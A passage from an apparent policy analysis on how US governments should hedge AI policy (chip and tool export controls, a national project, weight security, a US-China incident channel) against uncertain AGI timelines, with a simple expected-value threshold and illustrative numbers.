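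| National project | About a year of extra growth in computing power, if it is ready | Trillions of dollars and weaker competition | Barely | The project has to start years before a breakthrough, when the date is least certain. |
| Protection of model weights | Rivals find it harder to steal a decisive model | Security spending and somewhat slower research | Yes | Models are already worth stealing, so protection pays off long before AGI. |
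| Incident channel with China | Less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | Officials' time | Yes, by either side | AI agents already cause incidents, and a channel costs very little to keep open. |

A chip ban is easier to reverse in law than in practice. BIS can approve licences in weeks, but when it did so for the H200, Beijing blocked most of the deliveries. After twenty years of controls, Chinese companies would have software, engineers and suppliers built around domestic chips, and few would switch back. Sales are hard to reverse too. A mistaken chip sale does limited damage because the chip is out of date within a few years, but a chipmaking machine can keep producing new chips for decades. That is a good reason to control machines more strictly than chips when it is unclear when AGI will arrive, even though new machine controls help least if it arrives soon. They are probably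 most valuable between 2030 and 2045, the years the table skips, after they have reduced Chinese output and before Chinese toolmakers have caught up.

The remote-access rule is the easiest chip measure to adjust, but it pushes Chinese companies to train on their own chips, and Washington could not easily undo that effect.

A national project fares worst if the forecast is wrong. Congress would probably stop the spending well before 2045, but it could not easily recreate the separate companies that had merged into the project. The other drawbacks, such as concentrated power and a greater risk of sabotage, would begin as soon as the project did.

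Protecting weights means guarding them against theft, which is different from the export control on weights that BIS repealed in November 2026. Protection would be less valuable in World Seven, where everyone copies everything, because secrecy would gain little and slow the spread of American systems. But a company can still publish a model it has protected, while nobody can take back a stolen one. Only current models need protection, because old ones lose their value, so the cost doesn't accumulate over the years as a project's does.

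The incident channel can be too easy to reverse. Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A channel that closes whenever relations sour could be unavailable in the crisis it is meant for. The two governments also describe the new channel differently, with the White House statement referring to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference is harmless while American officials use SI to mean all AI, but it could cause trouble if Congress gave SI a narrower legal meaning.

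The case for a channel between the two governments barely depends on AGI. RAND (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting problem in a world full of autonomous agents. If so, the governments will need to explain accidents to each other in 2045 whether or not anyone has built AGI.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A government can act on a forecast of early AGI that proves wrong, or ignore one that proves right. Suppose a policy brings a net benefit b if AGI comes early and a net cost c if it comes late, and p is the probability that it comes early. The policy is worth adopting if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means that

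p > c ÷ (b + c)

Invented numbers illustrate how much the thresholds can differ. An incident channel with a benefit of 20 if AGI comes early and a loss of 1 if it comes late is worthwhile when p, the probability that AGI comes early, is above about 5 per cent. A chip ban with a benefit of 40 and a loss of 10 is worthwhile above 20 per cent. A national project with a benefit of 100 and a loss of 60 is worthwhile above 37.5 per cent, assuming it is ready in time. If it has only a one-in-four chance of being ready, its expected benefit falls to 25 and the threshold rises to 71 per cent.

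On these numbers, the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 would justify the channel and the ban, but not a project that will probably be late. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, and therefore less by 2030, so someone who trusts it would reject the ban. These forecasts use different definitions, and other values for b and c would give other answers. The case for the ban depends on the timeline here only because the ban does net harm if AGI is late. If keeping chips from weapons designers and hackers is worth more than the lost sales, that net harm (c) disappears and the ban is justified whatever the forecast.

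When a policy could make early AGI either safer or more dangerous, high stakes make the choice more important but don't show which option is better. People who fear early AGI sometimes argue that the stakes are so high that even a small probability justifies drastic action, and in the formula a big enough b does make any policy worthwhile. But the same stakes also support the opposite policy. A 5 per cent chance of a decisive Chinese lead is a reason to tighten chip controls, and a 5 per cent chance that tighter controls provoke an attack on Taiwan is a reason to loosen them. High stakes are likewise a reason both to race and to stop. This problem mostly doesn't affect weight security and incident channels, because it is hard to see how they would make an early breakthrough much worse. It does affect a national project and, to a lesser extent, strict chip controls.

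Failing to act on a true warning is usually worse than acting on a false one, because a government that is unprepared in 2028 gets no second attempt. This is the best argument for cheap preparation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it. *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments build capable regulators now, with flexible powers and access to companies' information, and decide later whether to regulate. Both proposals would still look sensible in 2045. But the regulators' powers would restrain no one until they were used, and if AI began to improve itself in 2027, officials might have only months to recognise it and act.

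The philosopher Toby Ord warns against using uncertainty as an excuse for picking a favourite date. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI but would not rule it out within nine months. He wants governments to hedge against early arrival and to start on treaties and institutions that take many years to build. An official who prepares only for 2028 will neglect that slow work, but planning only for 2045 will leave nothing ready if transformative AI arrives ten years before Ord's median.

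False alarms are harder to correct than they look, because supporters of a policy can keep moving the forecast date. If AGI was forecast "within three years" and has not arrived by 2031, they can say that it is coming in 2033, and by then companies and agencies will have built their plans around the policy. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after the government had stopped supporting it. Congress could give the more expensive measures an expiry date, so that someone has to argue for them again with newer evidence. It has already done so for the Pentagon's committee on AGI, but that committee costs almost nothing, and a chip ban or a national project needs an expiry date far more.
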